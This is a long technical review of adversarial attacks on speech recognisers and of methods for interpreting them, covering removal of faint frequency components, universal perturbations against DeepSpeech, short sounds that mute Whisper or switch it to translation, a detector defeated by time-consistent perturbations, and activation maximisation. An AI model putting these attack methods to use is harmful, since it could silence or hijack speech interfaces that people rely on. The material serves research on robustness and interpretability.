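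They applied this to recordings of 1,000 common English words and five recognisers: two Google services, Facebook's Wit, DeepSpeech, and Sphinx, an older system that relies mostly on other statistical methods. Every recogniser eventually got at least 85 per cent of the words wrong, with less distortion than a standard mobile-phone codec introduces. White noise was much less effective. When they added it to 100 single-word recordings, Google's recogniser got only 35 per cent wrong, even though a standard measure of telephone quality rated the noisy audio at 1.06 on a scale from 1 to 5.

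Abdullah and colleagues conclude that recognisers have unintentionally learned to depend on faint components, but the logarithm in the spectrogram suggests another explanation. Suppose one frequency band has an energy of 10,000 and its neighbour has an energy of 1. Deleting the weaker band removes a ten-thousandth of the energy. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, however, the weaker band falls from 0 to whatever floor the system uses for silence, perhaps −10, while the stronger band stays at 4. A negligible change in the waveform therefore becomes a very large change in the network's input. Ordinary recordings contain some background noise in every band, so such gaps would be very rare in the training data. The network could fail on them without having used the faint components to recognise words.

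One of their smaller experiments fits this second explanation. They trained five keyword recognisers, each on recordings without the components weaker than a set percentage of the strongest one (2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 per cent). These networks withstood the removal better than one trained on ordinary speech, but they were less accurate on ordinary speech, which still contains the faint components. Accuracy there was 85 per cent for the network trained on ordinary speech, 78.6 per cent for the one trained with the mildest removal and 37.8 per cent for the one trained with the harshest. A mismatch between training and test spectra would explain the errors both when faint components are removed and when they are restored. Abdullah and colleagues regard this experiment as preliminary, and it involved only ten keywords.

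Abdullah and colleagues also tested whether people could understand speech without the deleted components. In their study, 61 participants transcribed a telephone conversation of about a minute in which some words had been altered this way. For altered speech, 56 of the 61 were correct on the male voice and all 61 on the female voice; for unaltered speech, 60 were correct on each. A paired test on individual scores gave p = 0.024. Because they had set their significance threshold at 0.01, they reported no significant difference and concluded that the removal did not hinder comprehension. The difference would have been significant at the more common threshold of 0.05. The reported means, 98 per cent for unaltered speech and 90 for altered, suggest a modest loss, although the counts for the two voices imply a figure nearer 96 for altered speech. Most people clearly still understood speech that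 the recognisers got wrong, but the study doesn't establish that the removal had no effect on comprehension.

### Are vowels more susceptible?

To compare speech sounds, Abdullah and colleagues used TIMIT, a collection in which 630 speakers read ten sentences each and annotations mark where every phoneme begins and ends. They chose six speakers from each of four American dialect regions, which gave 240 recordings with about 7,600 phonemes. They altered one phoneme at a time, left the rest of the sentence unchanged, and searched for the smallest removal that changed the transcript. With the Fourier version, altering a vowel caused errors more often than altering a consonant, and required less removal, in all the recognisers they tested. With singular spectrum analysis, no group of phonemes stood out.

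They attribute this to formants, the resonances of the vocal tract that distinguish one vowel from another. Vowels are the most common phonemes in English and their formants are highly structured, so a recogniser may overfit to the exact patterns and fail when they change. They add that many recognisers analyse sound with a Fourier transform, so deleting tones alters the recogniser's input directly, whereas deleting one pattern in singular spectrum analysis may leave some energy at every frequency.

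A problem with this explanation is that formants are the strongest parts of a vowel, and the method deletes the weakest. A network that relied too much on formant peaks should perform well on a sound in which only the peaks remain. The explanation works only if the network also depends on the valleys between the peaks.

Vowel frequency alone does not explain the result either. The comparison uses a success rate for each phoneme, so having more vowels in the test does not raise their rate. Vowels are also common in the training data, but more examples of a sound would normally make a network better at recognising it under varied conditions.

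A stronger rival explanation is the distribution of energy. A vowel concentrates its energy in a few peaks, while a fricative such as "s" spreads it fairly evenly over a wide range. Imagine a vowel with eight components of strengths 10, 8, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and a fricative with strengths 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3. The effect of a removal then depends heavily on how the experimenter sets it:

| Rule | Removed from the vowel | Removed from the fricative |
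|---|---|---|
| delete everything below 30% of the strongest component | 6 components, 5% of the energy | nothing |
| delete the weakest half of the components | 4 components, 2% of the energy | 4 components, 38% of the energy |

Abdullah and colleagues describe the removal both as a threshold on strength and as a number of components. If a threshold decides what is removed, vowels would seem more susceptible simply because the same threshold deletes more of them. If the number of components is set instead, the fricative loses far more energy, and a higher error rate for vowels would be real evidence that the network treats them differently. Because the paper gives both descriptions, it is unclear how much of the vowel result comes from the threshold.

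Vowels also usually last longer than consonants such as "t" or "b", so altering a whole vowel changes more frames. A vowel contains cues to its neighbours, since its formants shift as the mouth moves from one consonant to the next. If altering a vowel causes an error, the network might therefore have misidentified the consonant beside it.

A second experiment by Abdullah and colleagues controlled for some of these differences. They deleted half of the components in a 31-millisecond window, whichever phoneme it fell on, and compared the transcripts of the whole sentence before and after. The damage did not vary noticeably with the type of phoneme. This does not refute the first experiment, which measured the smallest removal that causes an error rather than the overall similarity of two transcripts. But vowels showed no noticeable disadvantage when the length of the window and the share of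 components removed were equal, which favours the simpler explanations over a special reliance on formants. A direct test would compare error rates for vowels and consonants matched for duration and for the amount of energy removed.

### How far the effect of one phoneme reaches

The 31-millisecond experiment tested whether damage to one phoneme carries over to later words. Abdullah and colleagues chose this length because they took it to be the average length of a phoneme in their data, but their own counts cast doubt on that figure. Their recordings had about 32 phonemes each, which would last only one second at 31 milliseconds per phoneme, while a sentence such as "she had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year" takes most people about three seconds to read aloud. The window probably covered only part of a typical phoneme, which makes the size of the effect more remarkable.

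They measured the effect by cosine similarity. Each transcript becomes a list of word counts, and the similarity of two lists x and y is

cos(x, y) = x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖).

If "turn the kitchen light on" becomes "burn the kitchen light on", four of the five words match, so the similarity is 0.8. An unchanged transcript scores 1, and one with no words in common scores 0. The average similarity was 0.36 for Wit, 0.4 for DeepSpeech, 0.7 for its successor Deep Speech 2, and 0.78 for Google's standard recogniser. From these figures, Abdullah and colleagues estimated that one altered phoneme in a ten-word sentence would cause Wit to get the next seven words wrong and Google's recogniser the next two.

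The measure does not support such a specific claim, because word counts don't depend on order. "Turn the kitchen light off" also scores 0.8 whether the altered phoneme came at the beginning or end of the sentence. One of their examples from Google's recogniser even suggests an effect in the other direction. They altered what appears to be the first vowel of "choreographer" in "then the choreographer must arbitrate", and the output was "Democrat ographer must arbitrate". The output kept "must arbitrate" but lost "then the", which came before the altered word. Many recognisers use later sound as well as earlier sound, so errors before the altered moment are not surprising.

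Very different outcomes can also produce the same average. A recogniser that left 36 per cent of transcripts unchanged and got the rest completely wrong would have an average similarity of 0.36, the same as Wit's. After the removal, Wit transcribed the sentence about the dark suit as "nope" and "masquerade parties tax one's imagination" as "stop". In these cases the whole transcript was replaced, which is different from an error spreading from one word to the next. Measuring carry-over would require aligning the two transcripts and counting the errors at each distance before and after the altered phoneme.

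The experiment shows that a very short change can affect words well beyond it. Shared activations can carry the effect in any recogniser, and in an encoder-decoder model a wrong word can also cause the decoder to get the next one wrong. Abdullah and colleagues attribute the gap between DeepSpeech and Deep Speech 2 to differences in how the networks analyse sound. However, they ran Deep Speech 2 without a language model, which DeepSpeech normally uses. If a language model replaced several words to fit one wrong word, that could explain part of the gap.

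Context can also make up for a missing phoneme. In another test, Abdullah and colleagues replaced every amplitude reading in one phoneme with the largest value in the recording. A constant value has no pitch or formants, so this removed the phoneme and left only a click at each end. Google's transcript changed in only 43 per cent of cases, and in only 10 per cent when they replaced one reading in a hundred. More than half of the time, the surrounding sounds and the likely word sequences were enough to produce the original text. Measurements inside Deep Speech 2 are consistent with this. Removing the phoneme altered the activations most, relative to their size, in the early convolutional layers, and much less in the recurrent layers that combine information over time. The remaining difference was still large enough to change the words.

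### Transcribing the first part alone

An experimenter can also remove all the audio after a given moment. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) used this to detect adversarial perturbations. They transcribed the first part of a recording, usually half, on its own and compared the result with an equally long opening of the full transcript. For ordinary speech the two should agree, except perhaps for a word cut off at the boundary.

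In one example, DeepSpeech transcribed a full recording as "then good bye said the rats and they went home" and its first half alone as "then good bye said the raps". The second transcript differs from the first six words of the full one in a single word, an error rate of 17 per cent. After a targeted perturbation, DeepSpeech transcribed the full recording as "this is an adversarial example" but the first half alone as "thes on adequate". All three words differ from "this is an", an error rate of 100 per cent. Any threshold between these two rates would distinguish the original recording from the perturbed one.

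Yang and colleagues report the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen perturbed recording shows more disagreement than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For perturbations made with Carlini and Wagner's method, measuring disagreement by word error rate gave 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech. Using four-fifths of the recording and character error rate gave 0.969. A small recurrent network they trained to tell the two kinds of recording apart scored only 0.712 and 0.645.

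These scores could mean that the early part of the chosen sentence depends on sound that comes much later, or that cutting the recording disrupts the fragile perturbations, as any other change would. When Yang and colleagues rounded each amplitude reading to a multiple of 256, the error rate of perturbed LibriSpeech recordings, measured against the words actually spoken, fell to 28 per cent of its previous value. They overcame this by including the rounding in the search for perturbations, which then succeeded on 98 to 100 per cent of recordings but produced louder perturbations.

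Dependence on distant sound was harder to overcome. In one attempt, researchers perturbed each half of a recording separately so that it produced its part of a chosen sentence. When they joined the halves, the sentence did not appear in the transcript, although the sound within each half was unchanged. Joining two halves of ordinary speech had a negligible effect. DeepSpeech's response to a perturbation at one moment thus depended more on the rest of the recording than its response to normal speech did.

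Yang and colleagues next searched for perturbations that gave the right text both for the whole recording and for its first half. Tested at the halfway point, these reduced the detection score to 0.607 for words and 0.518 for characters. At two-thirds of the recording, which the search had not constrained, the scores were back at 0.957 and 0.965. A perturbation can therefore be made consistent over time wherever the search constrains it. The original perturbations were inconsistent because their objective scored only the complete transcript, so any combination of sounds that produced it would do.

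Abdullah and colleagues tried the same test on their removal method and obtained a score of 0.527, close to chance. They used 266 altered and 534 ordinary TIMIT recordings, and removed weak components throughout each altered one. The test probably fails because the method damages each stretch of speech separately, without aiming for a particular sentence. The first half therefore contains the same damage with or without the second half. If the recogniser gets the opening words wrong in the full recording, it tends to make the same errors when they are played alone, so the two transcripts match. The test compares a recogniser's transcripts only with each other, not with what the speaker said, so it cannot detect a consistent error.

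The comparison calls for some caution because Abdullah and colleagues tested Google's recogniser, not DeepSpeech, so the networks differed as well as the perturbations. They also left out the fifth of altered recordings for which Google returned no text, because two empty transcripts agree perfectly and would have counted as ordinary speech. Including those recordings would have made the test look even worse.

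### One perturbation for many recordings

Each perturbation in Yang and colleagues' experiments was fitted to a single recording. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) looked for one perturbation that would disturb DeepSpeech's transcript of almost any recording. Their search goes through 5,000 recordings, skipping those whose transcripts the current perturbation already changes enough. For each of the others, it uses the gradient to find a small addition that changes the transcript enough, adds it to the perturbation, and clips the result to the permitted size. The search repeats this process until the perturbation works on a sufficient share of recordings set aside for checking.

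The perturbation counted as successful only if the number of changed characters exceeded half the length of the original transcript. On recordings that had not been used to find it, the perturbation succeeded 89 per cent of the time when its peak was 32 decibels below the recording's, or about 2.4 per cent of the recording's peak. At 42 decibels below, it still succeeded 56 per cent of the time. Random noise with the same peak changed the transcripts far less.

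The perturbation lasted about nine seconds, and Neekhara and colleagues cut it to fit shorter recordings. It could not have been matched to particular words, because different recordings have different sounds at any given moment. DeepSpeech must therefore be sensitive to some patterns regardless of which phonemes they coincide with. Neekhara and colleagues take this as support for an idea from image research, that the boundaries between a network's answers have similar shapes around different inputs. But the perturbation overlapped all of the speech, so we can't tell from its success whether it masked the cues to the words or added misleading ones.

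### A short sound that ends the transcript

Placing the added sound entirely before the speech avoids this overlap. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, searched for a single sound that would cause Whisper to produce its end token before writing a word. They maximised

Π_j P(y_1 = end | a ⊕ x_j),

where a is the added sound, x_j is a recording, a ⊕ x_j is the one followed by the other, and y_1 is the first token of the transcript. The product runs over all the recordings in the training set, so the sound has to work before any of them. It lasted 0.64 seconds, and its readings never exceeded 0.02, which made it quieter than typical speech.

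The researchers made a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models and tested it on new LibriSpeech recordings. Between 97.8 and 99.7 per cent of the transcripts were empty, and their average length fell from nearly 18 words to less than one word. A random sound of the same length had no effect. On talks, television broadcasts and short read sentences, the sounds emptied more than 92 per cent of the transcripts for every model.

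Wong and Shen found that even weaker sounds worked on two of the smaller English-only models. A sound about 0.4 seconds long, with its readings limited to about 0.005, produced most of the effect. It was less effective when placed up to a second into the recording than at the start. They also tried an easier objective, which rewarded the end token anywhere within the first few tokens. This raised the share of empty transcripts from 80 to 98 per cent for the smallest model. For the larger one, the share fell from 95 to 23 per cent, but that search had not converged. Most of their results come from single runs.

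The experiment by Raina and colleagues shows that sound alone can trigger Whisper's end token, but it doesn't identify the cue that triggers the token in ordinary speech. They call the added sound an acoustic realisation of the end token, but several of their results make it doubtful that Whisper has learned a sound for "stop" the way it has learned sounds for words. The added sound spreads its energy fairly evenly over all frequencies and would probably resemble static, so it has little in common with a pause or the falling pitch at the end of a sentence. A sound made for the tiny model had no effect on the base, small or medium ones, although all of them transcribe the same words from the same speech. Raina and colleagues conclude that the end token has no real sound and that the search finds a different sound for each model.

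Whether the medium model stops depends on more than the added sound. The sound for that model emptied 97.8 per cent of English transcripts, but only 10.5 per cent of outputs when Raina and colleagues set the same model to translate French speech into English. The figure was 50.7 per cent for German, 21.7 for Russian and 15.5 for Korean. For the tiny model, it stayed above 94 per cent in all four languages. Both the spoken language and the task had changed, so either or both could explain the medium model's lower figures. Transcribing the same French recordings with the added sound would separate the two effects.

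### Stopping early and misrecognising speech

An empty transcript has two possible causes. The added sound may damage the encoding of the speech so much that the decoder can't recover the words from it. Or the encoding may still contain the words, but the added sound makes the end token more probable than the first word.

The few transcripts that were not empty support the second explanation. Raina and colleagues compared them with transcripts of the same recordings without the added sound. For the tiny model, the word error rate between the two was 88.4 per cent, made up of 85.4 points of deletions, 2.3 of substitutions and 0.4 of insertions. For the medium model, deletions accounted for 43.8 of 50.8 points. Damage to the encoding should have produced many wrong words, as perturbations laid over the speech do. Instead, the decoder left words out and mostly kept the rest unchanged.

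These cases amount to only about 12 recordings for the tiny model and 65 for the medium one, and they are much longer than the rest, averaging 75 and 43 words respectively. Whisper processes sound in 30-second pieces. At the average pace of this test set, 75 words take about 26 seconds, so some of the tiny model's recordings may have run into a second piece that did not contain the added sound, and the correct words could have come from there. This is less likely for the medium model, whose recordings would have lasted about 15 seconds on average.

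Whisper also has a separate output for detecting whether a recording contains speech. Raina and colleagues found that this output never classified the recordings they had muted as "no speech", so Whisper did not stop early because it had classified them as silence. But their check only shows whether the estimated probability of speech crossed the threshold, so the added sound could have lowered that probability by a smaller amount.

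They also computed how strongly small changes to each part of the input affected the first token. When the added sound muted the tiny model, the gradient was about 170 times as large for that sound as for the speech. When it failed, the gradient was about twice as large for the speech as for the added sound. This method measures which part of the input could most easily change the decision to stop, but not whether the words were still present in the encoding.

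That uncertainty remains because the added sound can change how Whisper encodes the speech after it, even though the speech is unaltered. Experimenters could test this directly by blocking the end token and letting the decoder continue. If the decoder then produced the correct sentence, the encoding must have retained the words. They could also use activation patching to replace the encoded speech with the encoding from a run without the added sound. If the transcript were still empty, the encoding of the added sound would be enough to stop the decoder.

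*Controlling Whisper* (Raina and Gales, 2024) comes closer to answering the question, because its added sound changes the decoder's task without stopping its output. Whisper can also translate speech into English when the decoder's prompt specifies that task. Raina and Gales left the prompt set to transcription and searched for a sound that would make the medium model translate instead. With a 5.12-second sound, 98.2 per cent of the output for French speech was English. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, was 17.5, compared with 17.4 when they selected translation in the prompt. The decoder could hardly have translated words missing from the encoding, so the encoding must have kept most of the French speech.

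This sound was loud, with sample values that could reach 2.0, twice the usual maximum for a digital recording. When it was restricted to the length and limit that Raina and colleagues used for muting, 0.64 seconds and 0.02, only 43 per cent of the output for French speech was in English. With those settings, muting made the same medium model produce empty transcripts for 97.8 per cent of English recordings. Although the speech was different, the gap suggests that stopping is easier to trigger than a change of task, perhaps because one wrong token is enough to end a transcript, while a translation requires the decoder to keep choosing English words.

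Even when the added sound was weakened, the network transcribed each recording almost entirely in English or almost entirely in French. A stronger sound only increased the share of recordings transcribed in English. An early word in one language probably makes the decoder continue in that language for the rest of the sentence. If so, the added sound needs to influence only the first few tokens.

The result for French holds less well for German and Russian. With the strong version of the sound, about 95 per cent of the output was in English for both languages, but the BLEU score fell from 18.9 to 13.0 for German and from 14.6 to 10.4 for Russian. Too few recordings stayed in the original language to account for these drops, so the added sound must also have impaired either the encoding of the speech or the decoder's translation of it.

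## Synthesising the sound a network scores highest for a word or a unit

Activation maximisation does not need a recording, unlike a perturbation, whose result depends partly on the speech it alters. The experimenter picks a number that the network computes, such as its score for the word "stop" or the activation of a single unit, and changes the input step by step until that number is as high as possible. If the result sounds like "stop", the network may have learned roughly what listeners know about the word. The strength of that conclusion depends on what limited the search to speech-like sounds.

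### Climbing the gradient

Soomro and colleagues, in *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances*, write each step of the search as

x_(n+1) = x_n + α · ∇h(x_n),

where x_n is the input after n steps, h is the chosen score, α is the step size, and ∇h is the gradient of the score. As in a search for perturbations, the network's weights stay fixed, but nothing in this rule limits how far the input can move.

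In the toy layer, the score for "yes" is x3 − x1, so the gradient is (−1, 0, 1) everywhere. Ten steps from (2, 1, 3) with α = 0.5 lead to (−3, 1, 8) and raise the score from 1 to 11. The score would keep rising for as long as the search ran. The middle number stays at 1 because it doesn't affect the score.

In a real network the gradient changes along the way, and the search usually ends at a local maximum that depends on where it began. Noise contains no speech, so if the search starts from noise, any speech in the result must have come from the search. Starting from a recording shows what to increase or reduce in it to raise the score, but most of the speech in the result was already in the recording.

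A simpler method is to play many recordings to the network and note which ones activate a unit most. The main reason to synthesise an input instead, given in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), is that optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely occurs alongside the cause. Suppose a unit responds to "s", and every "s" in the collection comes just before a vowel. The top recordings will all contain vowels, but a synthesised input will contain one only if the vowel itself raises the unit's activation.

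### Why the result rarely sounds like speech

A one-second word fills a spectrogram of about 80 bands by 100 frames, or about 8,000 numbers. In speech, neighbouring numbers rise and fall together, because the mouth moves little from one frame to the next and each resonance covers several bands. The update rule changes every number separately. As with perturbations, the score may rise steeply when the numbers change in ways they never do in real recordings, and the search then makes those changes.

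Soomro and colleagues ran an unconstrained search on a word classifier. The search altered scattered single cells of the spectrogram in a pattern that looked random, yet the classifier nearly always gave the intended word. Park (2025), in *Investigating the Invertibility of Multimodal Latent Spaces*, obtained a similar result with Whisper large-v3, even though it was trained on far more speech than the classifier. Park started from random noise and optimised the spectrogram towards a chosen sentence. Whisper transcribed the sentence correctly, but Park describes the sound as chaotic and incoherent.

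### Searching through a speech generator

Image researchers met the same problem earlier. Nguyen and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, placed an image generator in front of the network and searched the generator's input. For sound, let G be a generator that turns a short list of numbers, the code z, into a spectrogram. The rule becomes

z_(n+1) = z_n + α · J(z_n)ᵀ ∇h(G(z_n)),

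where J records how each number in the spectrogram changes with each number in the code. The search can now reach only spectrograms that the generator can produce.

Soomro and colleagues compared the two searches on a convolutional classifier for the 35 words of Speech Commands, which took mel spectrograms as input. It classified 82.75 per cent of test recordings correctly. For the generator, they trained an autoencoder to compress spectrograms from the same collection into codes and reconstruct them, then kept only the decoder, the half that turns a code back into a spectrogram. They ran both searches from 10,000 random starts for each word. To check the results, they trained a second classifier to the same specification and did not use it in the searches.

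| Measure | Search on the spectrogram | Search through the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Probed classifier gives the intended word | 96.8% | 92.1% |
| Second classifier gives the intended word | 7.6% | 67.5% |
| Words with a mean rating above 1.5, starting from noise | 1 of 35 | 23 of 35 |
| Mean rating, starting from a recording | 3.58 | 2.97 |

With the decoder, the search succeeded slightly less often on the probed classifier, but its results transferred far better to the second one. They also looked more like speech, with horizontal bands resembling formants. The second classifier's scores varied widely between words. For most intended words they lay between 0.12 and 0.92, but the classifier tended to label spectrograms made for "up", "tree" and "go" as other words.

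Soomro and colleagues converted the spectrograms to audio with WaveNet, a speech synthesiser that others had trained on a separate collection of speech. Paid listeners on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then rated the clarity from 1, "completely unclear speech", to 5. The WaveNet conversion alone limited even the original recordings to about 4. A mean of 1.5 is therefore a low threshold, roughly what a sample would get if half its listeners found no speech in it and the rest called it poor. For "backward" and "forward", the decoder gave no advantage.

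The listeners also knew the intended word, because the rating page displayed it. Someone who has just read "stop" can hear it in a sound that would otherwise mean nothing. Soomro and colleagues also had listeners rate only samples that had reached their target. In a stricter test, listeners would have picked the word from the list of 35 without a hint.

When the searches started from recordings, the ranking reversed and the unconstrained search was rated higher. It left most of the speech in place, whereas passing a recording through the autoencoder smoothed it and added artefacts before the search began. The higher rating therefore reflects the starting recording and isn't evidence that the unconstrained search found better speech.

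Soomro and colleagues also tried to find out why the classifier got 17.25 per cent of its test recordings wrong. They encoded the recordings, moved each code towards its correct word, and plotted the codes before and after on a two-dimensional map. Codes in crowded regions moved most. Codes for the same word moved in the same direction whoever was speaking, while codes from the same speaker moved away from each other. The researchers took this as a strong indication that differences between speakers had caused many of the errors.

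The map isn't enough to support that conclusion. The search pushed every code towards its own word, so the codes would probably move into separate groups by word whatever had caused the errors. The mapping method, t-SNE, is designed to keep near neighbours together but distorts larger distances, so the directions of movement are hard to interpret. Comparing error rates between speakers, or changing the voice in a misclassified recording while keeping the word, would test the explanation directly.

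### Does natural sound come from the generator?

The decoder was trained on recordings of all 35 words, so when it helps produce a sound like "stop", most of the resemblance may come from the decoder's own training.

A small generator for the toy layer shows how this can mislead. It turns a single number z into the input (2 − z, 1 + z, 2 + z), so the second number always rises with the third. Searching over z raises the score, because x3 − x1 equals 2z. As z goes from 0.5 to 2, the input goes from (1.5, 1.5, 2.5) to (0, 3, 4). The layer ignores the second number, which doubles only because the generator ties it to the third, but an observer might conclude that the layer responds to it.

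Suppose a classifier recognises "six" only by the two bursts of hiss at its ends. An unconstrained search for the sound it scores highest would produce hiss. A generator trained on whole words might be unable to make those bursts without the vowel between them, so a search restricted to its output would return a complete "six". Listeners would recognise the word, and the classifier would appear to have learned its vowel.

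A method that Liao and colleagues published in 2026 gives direct evidence that natural speech and the network's response can come apart. They start from a recording x, convert it into features with WavLM, a self-supervised speech network, alter the features slightly, and turn them back into audio with HiFi-GAN, a vocoder (a network that generates a waveform from a compact description of speech):

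x_adv = V(E(x) + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ 0.1 · ‖E(x)‖.

E is WavLM, V is the vocoder, and δ is the change to the features. Over 50 steps, the search lowers the probability that Whisper small assigns to the correct transcript. Penalties discourage abrupt changes in the features over time and excess energy above 6,000 hertz.

Whisper small's word error rate rose from 4.75 to 75.4 per cent on the altered speech. When Liao and colleagues removed the term that lowers the probability of the correct transcript, the rate was 6.6 per cent, so resynthesis alone accounted for little of the rise. Ten volunteers transcribed the altered speech with a word error rate of 5.47 per cent and judged 86 per cent of the altered recordings indistinguishable from the originals. The search was designed to find disagreement between network and listener, unlike activation maximisation. But the result shows that a vocoder can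 produce speech that people understand and the network does not, so restricting a search to a generator's outputs does not guarantee that the network and listeners will agree.

The search space can also determine what kind of sound comes out. Huang and Toda (2026), in *Attacking UTMOS*, studied a network that predicts how listeners will rate the quality of speech. They searched for sounds that moved far from a clean recording while the predicted rating stayed high. Searching directly on the waveform produced strong white noise at the first step, and later steps adjusted the noise until the rating recovered. Searching through the HiFi-GAN vocoder, or through the decoder of the EnCodec audio codec, changed the speech gradually. Huang and Toda point out that a vocoder trained on clean speech might turn almost any spectrogram into clean speech. They hypothesise that the waveform search moved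 away from speech at once because nothing constrained it to speech-like sounds.

Huang and Toda's optimiser may have contributed to the differences in sound. Its first step changes every sample of a waveform by about 0.01, the full step size they used for waveforms, however small the gradient. That alone would add a hiss. All three searches probed the same network, so the differences came from how Huang and Toda ran them.

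Choosing search settings by how realistic the results are makes the problem worse. Mishra, Stoller and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks*, used a generator to study a network that detects singing in music. They introduced a measure that favours settings whose results produce activations similar to those for real recordings. Maximising the score for singing gave sounds with vocal qualities, and minimising it gave sounds without them. We can learn about the network from this difference, because the same generator was available in both searches, but not from the realism of the sounds, which the generator and the measure both favoured.

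That contrast also limits how far the objection applies to Soomro and colleagues' work. Their decoder had learned to rebuild spectrograms without being told which word each contained, so only the classifier could direct the search towards "stop" rather than "dog". If the result is recognisably "stop", the classifier must have learned some difference between "stop" and the other words, but the result does not show which part of the sound carries that difference.

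### What the usual checks can settle

A second classifier can expose results that depend on peculiarities of the first. Soomro and colleagues used each word as a target equally often, so a classifier whose answers were unrelated to the targets would agree with them 1 time in 35 (2.9 per cent), whichever words it favoured. The second classifier agreed with the target for 7.6 per cent of the unconstrained spectrograms, which is above chance, but nearly all of their effect was specific to the probed classifier.

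The 67.5 per cent for the decoder is harder to interpret. The second classifier had the same design and was trained on the same collection, so it had probably learned many of the same shortcuts. If both relied on hiss to recognise "six", both would label a hiss "six". The decoder's output also resembles the recordings used to train both classifiers, and the two would often agree on such sounds without any search. A useful baseline would generate spectrograms from random codes, keep those that the first classifier already labels "stop", and count how often the second agrees. If the second also agreed about two-thirds of the time, the search would have added little.

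Repeating the search from several starting points tests whether the result depends on the initial noise. If the searches produce distinct sounds, the unit may respond to several things, which a single example would hide. Soomro and colleagues searched from many starting points but report success rates, and did not measure how similar the results for one word were. More starting points cannot remove the generator's influence, because every search uses the same generator.

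Repeating the search with an untrained network is a better test of where the naturalness comes from. The experimenter keeps the same decoder and classifier structure but gives the classifier random weights. Soomro and colleagues did not run this comparison. Any speech-like results would have to come from the decoder, since the classifier has learned nothing. If trained and untrained classifiers gave equally speech-like sounds but only the trained one gave the right words, the decoder would account for the naturalness and the classifier for the choice of word. Poor results from the untrained network would be ambiguous, because random weights can also leave the search with a weak gradient.

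None of these checks identifies the cues within the word that the classifier uses. To find them, the experimenter has to alter the synthesised sound, for instance by removing the vowel from "six" and testing whether the score falls. The experimenter can also train the generator without any recordings of "six". If the search still produced the word, the generator could not simply have reproduced a training recording of it, though it might have assembled the word from sounds in other words.

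### Preferred inputs without a generator

Searching without a generator avoids the objection if something else keeps the result readable. In *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models*, Krug and Stober (2020) studied an 11-layer convolutional CTC model trained on LibriSpeech without phoneme labels.

They first determined which units respond to a given phoneme. For each occurrence, they centred the activations on the moment that mattered most for the predicted letter, where the product of activation and gradient was largest. They averaged the activations over all occurrences, subtracted the average for the whole collection, and scaled down values with little influence on the prediction. The resulting neuron activation profile shows how each unit's response to the phoneme differs from its usual activity over time.

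For each phoneme, the method searched for one input that would jointly excite the five units with the largest responses. If a unit's activity normally fell during the phoneme, the search lowered it instead. The search started from near-zero noise (standard deviation 0.001) and ran for only 16 steps. Penalties on the size of the input kept it from growing where growth did little to produce the desired responses.

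In the second layer, the input for the vowel /AE/, as in "cat", had high energy near 700 and 1,900 hertz. These are typical formants for that vowel, and also appeared when Krug and Stober averaged real spectrograms of it. The input for /T/ had several rapid drops from high to low energy across most frequencies, like the sudden changes around a "t". The search used no model of speech, so these patterns had to come from the network and from the choice of units.

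Choosing the filters that respond most strongly to a sound can by itself make the synthesised input resemble that sound. For example, suppose we have 256 filters with random weights, each covering the 128 bands of one frame, and we pick the five with the strongest positive or negative responses to a given spectrum. For such simple filters, the input that best reproduces those responses together is the sum of their weights, with the sign reversed for those that respond negatively. Its cosine similarity to the spectrum will average about 0.47, although the filters have learned nothing. With filters covering ten frames, the average falls to about 0.16. Running the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the /AE/ pattern comes from this selection.

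A related experiment failed to produce such patterns. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps*, Krug and Stober (2019) trained a network that placed similar filters next to each other on a grid. They chose the three-by-three block of filters that responded most to a phoneme, and synthesised inputs to activate those filters singly and together. None of the inputs resembled the phoneme. Krug and Stober concluded that the response was spread over many parts of the grid, so one block accounted for only part of it. For example, many regions were strongly active for /T/.

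Krug and Stober left out the inputs synthesised for the deeper layers of the 2020 network, which had repeating patterns that differed between phonemes but did not look natural. They note that stronger penalties might make these inputs more natural but could also mislead. Their clear results therefore concern an early layer, where units cover short stretches of sound and a spectrum describes reasonably well what activates them.

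### What excites Whisper's units

The main published descriptions of Whisper's units rely on real recordings. In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, Reid (2023) played 10,000 two-second clips to Whisper tiny and listened to the moments that most strongly activated each of 50 units in the third of its four encoder layers. She matched 37 units to speech sounds such as "m", "sh" or "p", two to noise, and one to a microphone turning on. The remaining ten had no clear match. In comments on the forum version, she reports finding no recognisable sounds for units in the first two layers, and guesses that these units respond to patterns of frequency.

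Reid also listened to clips that excited a unit only moderately. One unit responded to "sh", "ch" and "j" at different strengths, and another to hard "c" and "g". Activation maximisation looks for the strongest response, so it could miss sounds that excite the unit less. Reid lists the lack of a synthesis method as a limitation, because her descriptions of units can include only sounds that were in the clips.

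In *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, Sadov confirmed that the first unit responds to "m" but found that its lowest activations also occurred on "m". In another unit, strong positive activations often had negative ones on either side. Sadov takes this as evidence that the units do not represent speech sounds on a simple scale from absent to present.

The function that produces the activations, GELU, may explain both findings. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, but it dips to −0.17 when its input is about −0.75. If a unit's input climbs from −3 to 3 during an "m" and then falls back, the output passes through this dip at the beginning and at the end. The lowest activations would then mark the edges of the sound that the unit detects. Minimising GELU's output would lead to the same dip, which is a good reason to optimise its input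 instead, as Krug and Stober did.

Later work describes combinations of units, called features. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, trained sparse autoencoders on the encoders of Whisper small and HuBERT. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features, here about 50 out of 6,144. To see what a feature responds to, they averaged one-second spectrograms centred on the moments when it was most active. In HuBERT, this revealed one feature that marks the beginning of speech and another that marks its end. An automatic captioning system was less precise, and described a feature that responds to "ba" as "a man is speaking".

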